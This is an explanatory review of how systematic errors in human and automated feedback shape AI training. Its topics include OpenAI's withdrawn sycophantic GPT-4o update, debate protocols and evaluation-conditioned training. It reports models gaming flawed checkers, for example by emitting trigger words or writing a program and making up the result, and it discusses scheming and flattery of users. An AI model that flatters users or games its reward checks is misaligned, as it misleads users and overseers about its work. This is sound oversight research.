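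Rewards based on a checklist instead of human preferences can still favor longer replies. In one case described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, items that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the checklist's weight. Longer replies satisfied more of these items, and replies grew longer during training.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

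OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small change in the weight of a new reward can have a large effect. In an invented example, the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a plain one, while users' ratings score it 1 point above. If developers add the ratings with a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply's total score is still 0.1 points lower. With β at 0.2 and both replies equally likely at first, the trained policy gives the flattering reply 38% of the time. At a weight of 0.6, its total is 0.1 points higher than the plain reply's, and its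 share rises to 62%. OpenAI diagnosed the problem after the event, and its explanation doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's standard evaluations before release missed the problem. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. User ratings had helped train the model, and user reactions then helped OpenAI decide it was ready. If people enjoy being flattered, training and testing contained the same error, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, where the test labels shared the training labels' bias. ChatGPT's users also rate replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

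### Random and systematic errors in automatic rewards

For tasks such as maths and programming, developers can replace human raters with an automatic checker that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs a program on tests. Researchers know the true answers to these tasks, so they can compare random and systematic errors more cleanly than they can with human preferences.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, both at random. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

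J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both shares equal η, this is 1 − 2η, the same factor as in the formula for random label errors. In theory, a policy still learns the task if J is positive, though more slowly.

In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though J was higher, at 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and training method.

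In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with several systematic ones. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals. With a perfect checker, both improved from about 20% to about 90%. The table shows the results when they built errors into the checker.

| Checker's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones at random | Slower, usually with a similar final result |
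| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

When the checker systematically rejected right answers, it did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. One model learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected English. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm. The training method compares four attempts at each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. Once the checker accepts all four, their scores no longer differ, so the model has nothing to learn from and stops improving.

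The two trigger words affected accuracy differently because each came with a different way of answering. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. A model that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote a program and made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging, for each trigger, the true quality of answers that contain it relative to other attempts at the same problem. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while common triggers with a positive average usually led to an early plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear during training.

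The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how much its errors harmed the trained models. In one comparison, one version of the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the right number, and another accepted errors on only one side. The one-sided version was more accurate at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, apparently because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

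These errors were artificial, but real checkers have produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept replies opening with phrases typical of careful reasoning. A policy trained on its judgments came to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, half of the training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

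Not every systematic error leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that existing tests accept, rather than errors added by researchers. Gupta and Joshi summarise a case of this kind, in which the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. A policy can exploit an error only if it triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour.

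A checker's error rate can also change with problem difficulty and during training. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one checker without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. An error rate measured on easy problems, or on a weaker model's answers, would have given little indication of either change.

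Occasional reliable rewards can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one training step in ten, the models that had stopped improving early mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

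## Biased judges and methods that allow for them

Egashira and colleagues limited the damage from a faulty checker by using a perfect one on some training steps. Many hard questions have no perfect checker, so researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to help people judge answers they couldn't check alone. One of the field's main proposals is *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if true arguments tend to persuade people more than false ones.

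Two biases could distort human judgments. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and *confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A judge who knows that a model is usually right is at risk of both.

### An earlier success reanalysed

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU, a set of factual exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may simply have led to longer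 conversations, but the same pattern would also appear if people answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest.

That strategy can beat the chatbot without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The strategy gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, right, even though the person catches none of the chatbot's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The advantage disappears once a newer chatbot knows everything the person knows.

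The strategy doesn't explain the results on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. Outside knowledge doesn't help with those questions, and the length of the conversation wasn't significantly related to accuracy.

### Judges who talk to the model

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose two-choice questions that few participants could answer from memory. The subjects were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 online workers answered one question on each subject, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before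 the conversation.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 55% |
| After talking to the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants would have done slightly better by copying the model every time. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but they raised accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

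According to the extended version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Participants would find fewer contradictions in a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

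Participants were right on 38% of the questions that the chatbot got wrong and about 82% of those it got right. If their judgements became training labels, the true answers would match roughly 71% of the labels, while the chatbot's answers would match up to roughly 77%. A student that could predict both would therefore lower its loss by predicting the chatbot's answers rather than the true ones.

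### Judges who check the answer online

The judges had better conditions in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their confidence in each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final verdict. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received research questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

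Participants who received the lists were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from 74% for the others. Among the first 67 people, those with the lists did significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and were free to take longer. When experts examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, they judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

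After researching online, participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. One participant who backed a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

A judge can reasonably become more confident after finding no objection. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But when the research exposes a mistake, the judge's confidence drops to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they either gave supporting evidence too much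 weight or found sources that misled them.

Paying for more checking on hard tasks may make labels more confident without correcting the wrong ones. In that case, keeping only the confident labels would not reliably remove the errors. A majority vote may not help either, because annotators who have all read the same wrong answer are likely to make the same mistake.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73% accuracy. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored lower than nearly all of those participants. The group is too small to support firm conclusions. But if people who haven't seen the model's answer make errors less like the model's, their labels could be better for training even at the same accuracy.

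Recchia and colleagues caution that their results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested simple forms of help on two-choice questions with non-expert judges, and they didn't test debates with several rounds. In other studies, debate has beaten a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method using human judges did better than simply showing those judges the answer a leading model chooses.

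### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, accepts that some human judgements will stay wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how a debate could be safe anyway. In the theory of debate, a claim breaks down into smaller claims, and these break down further until a person can answer the questions at the bottom. Irving treats the people who answer as an oracle

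H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. The assumption about their errors is

P(H is wrong on x) ≤ ε, when x is drawn from μ

where μ is a distribution of questions and ε is a small number such as 0.01. The errors may be entirely systematic, and nobody needs to know where they are.

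In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also change people's answers however he likes on any set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. If people err on at most that share, Bob can correct every mistake that would help Alice prove something false. But he can also make correct answers wrong, so Alice can prove a true claim only if her argument still works after any changes he is allowed to make.

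Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. The table shows what happens to four arguments for a true claim when people answer every question correctly.

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must replace to defeat it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, all of them needed | 1 | Bob |
| Five separate reasons, any one of them enough | 5 | Bob |
| Eleven separate reasons, any one of them enough | 11 | Alice |
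| A majority of 25 checks | 13 | Alice |

Now suppose the claim is false, and people wrongly accept ten of Alice's eleven reasons. Bob corrects those ten answers, and people have already rejected the eleventh reason, so Alice loses. She would have won if Bob could not replace answers. Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is less clear what happens when their abilities are limited.

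A complete list of the questions Bob wants to override could be impossibly long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Asking the copy random questions drawn from μ would show whether it overrides too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance.

The choice of μ matters as much as the size of ε. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally see, but skilled debaters could steer towards strange questions, nearly all of them from that 1%. If μ describes normal questions, Bob can override almost every answer in the debate, and true claims lose along with false ones. If μ describes the questions that come up in the debate, people are wrong far more often than ε allows, and the guarantee no longer holds.

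In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Dai also doubted that hard questions usually have such robust arguments. As an analogy, Dai imagined an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers may bear on a particular program, so Bob could override all of them.

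Irving answered the question about ε with two suggestions. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and developers can compare these with ordinary answers to get some idea of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

Both suggestions have limits. Extra effort reveals only the errors it corrects, and the freelancers who spent 20 minutes on research often became more confident in a wrong answer. A team of experts should do better, unless they share the misconception. Raising ε as far as the work allows shows how much error the developers can guard against, but not how much people make. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought any single error rate was too crude, because people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated,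 and a manipulator can choose the direction of the error.

Other recent protocols also favour arguments that don't depend on a few answers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win by finding an argument with low sensitivity, which roughly means that few individual changes to its parts could reverse the conclusion. Developers can allow more sensitive arguments by repeating the debate more times. The number of repetitions is proportional to ρ^d × log n, where ρ sets how much sensitivity they allow, d is the number of levels in the argument and n is the length of the problem. Doubling ρ in a four-level argument requires 16 times as many repetitions. This protocol and the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) rely on human judgement at the lowest level, where a shared misconception could still decide the outcome.

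### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-conditioned training* uses flawed feedback but adds a description of its flaws. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) began each training prompt with a label describing the evaluator. After training, they used a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hoped the model would associate the errors with the descriptions instead of learning them as part of the task. The confidence loss discussed earlier, by contrast, lets a student model disagree with its supervisor without a description of the supervisor's errors.

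In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues tested political balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6,480 prompts from four political positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these responses, each labeled with its political position, and then tested it with "unbiased", a label it had never seen. Each of the 1,350 tests paired two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had treated them alike.

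Harris and colleagues' second experiment studied agreement with users who are wrong, which human preferences can also teach. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage. In testing, they set the label to 0%, lower than any value used in training.

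| | Even-handed on politics | Agreed with wrong sums |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 47.4% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% |

Shuffled labels gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the labels' content, not the extra text. In the political experiment, though, the model was most even-handed before any of this training. Training on the slanted responses lowered its score by 32 points, and correct labels reduced that loss by 15 points. The grader and the writer of the training responses are also closely related models, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gain.

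The arithmetic result is an average over nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the label and three stayed sycophantic. Since s averages 1, a model without labels gets the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong sum as for correcting it. Labels identify the examples where s is below 1, about half of the training set, and in those a model gets more reward for correcting the user. The labelled model was therefore trained directly to give honest answers and only had to extend this to a stricter evaluator. Like the planted quirks discussed earlier, this is an easier case than a misconception that all annotators share.

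Someone must also know about the bias and be able to describe it. Harris and colleagues created the biases themselves, so their labels were exact. Developers could probably write a label for the bias that Recchia and colleagues found, such as "the evaluator has read the model's answer and tends to trust it", but they can't write one for a misconception they share with their annotators.

Harris and colleagues respond that a label doesn't have to be perfect, because describing accurately how one gives feedback is easier than giving accurate feedback. They are less sure how to rule out that a model might treat the description of an ideal evaluator as implausible and keep answering as the evaluators in its training data would. They think the description will influence the model to some extent, but their experiments used very simple tasks and can't settle the question.

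### Ten papers that share an assumption

Hidden errors matter most when a decision rests on many judgements. Several AI companies hope to use AI agents to research how to make the next generation of AI safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work consists of judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere. Agents trained on people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

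Several papers can also share one source of error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not *scheming*, meaning that it doesn't covertly pursue a hidden goal. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if they all rest on the same doubtful theory of how AI agents behave, the risk is much higher, even if no paper contains any other mistake.

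As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper is twice as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading them, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, roughly fifty times as high.

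Human research has correlated errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when the researchers are copies of one model with the same training. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could tip off the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

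Debate doesn't obviously solve this, because some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain, correlated answers.

Readers who know that AI research contains hidden errors may trust it less, but this only partly helps. If they discount each of the ten papers so that it multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, they will put the risk at 1.7%. If they applied the same doubt to the theory the papers share, they should put it at about 6.5%. Discounting papers one at a time doesn't account for what they have in common. Heavier discounting could avoid false confidence, but would waste much of the research.

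Jan Leike of Anthropic gives a more optimistic reply in *Alignment is not solved*, describing the automation of research as a series of small improvements, so that safeguards can improve along with the models. Gradual change gives people more chances to notice errors that eventually show up, but it helps less with an error that leaves no visible trace until a much more capable system is in use.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that agents could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate research. Such tests need questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, or finished research projects too recent for the agents to have seen in training.
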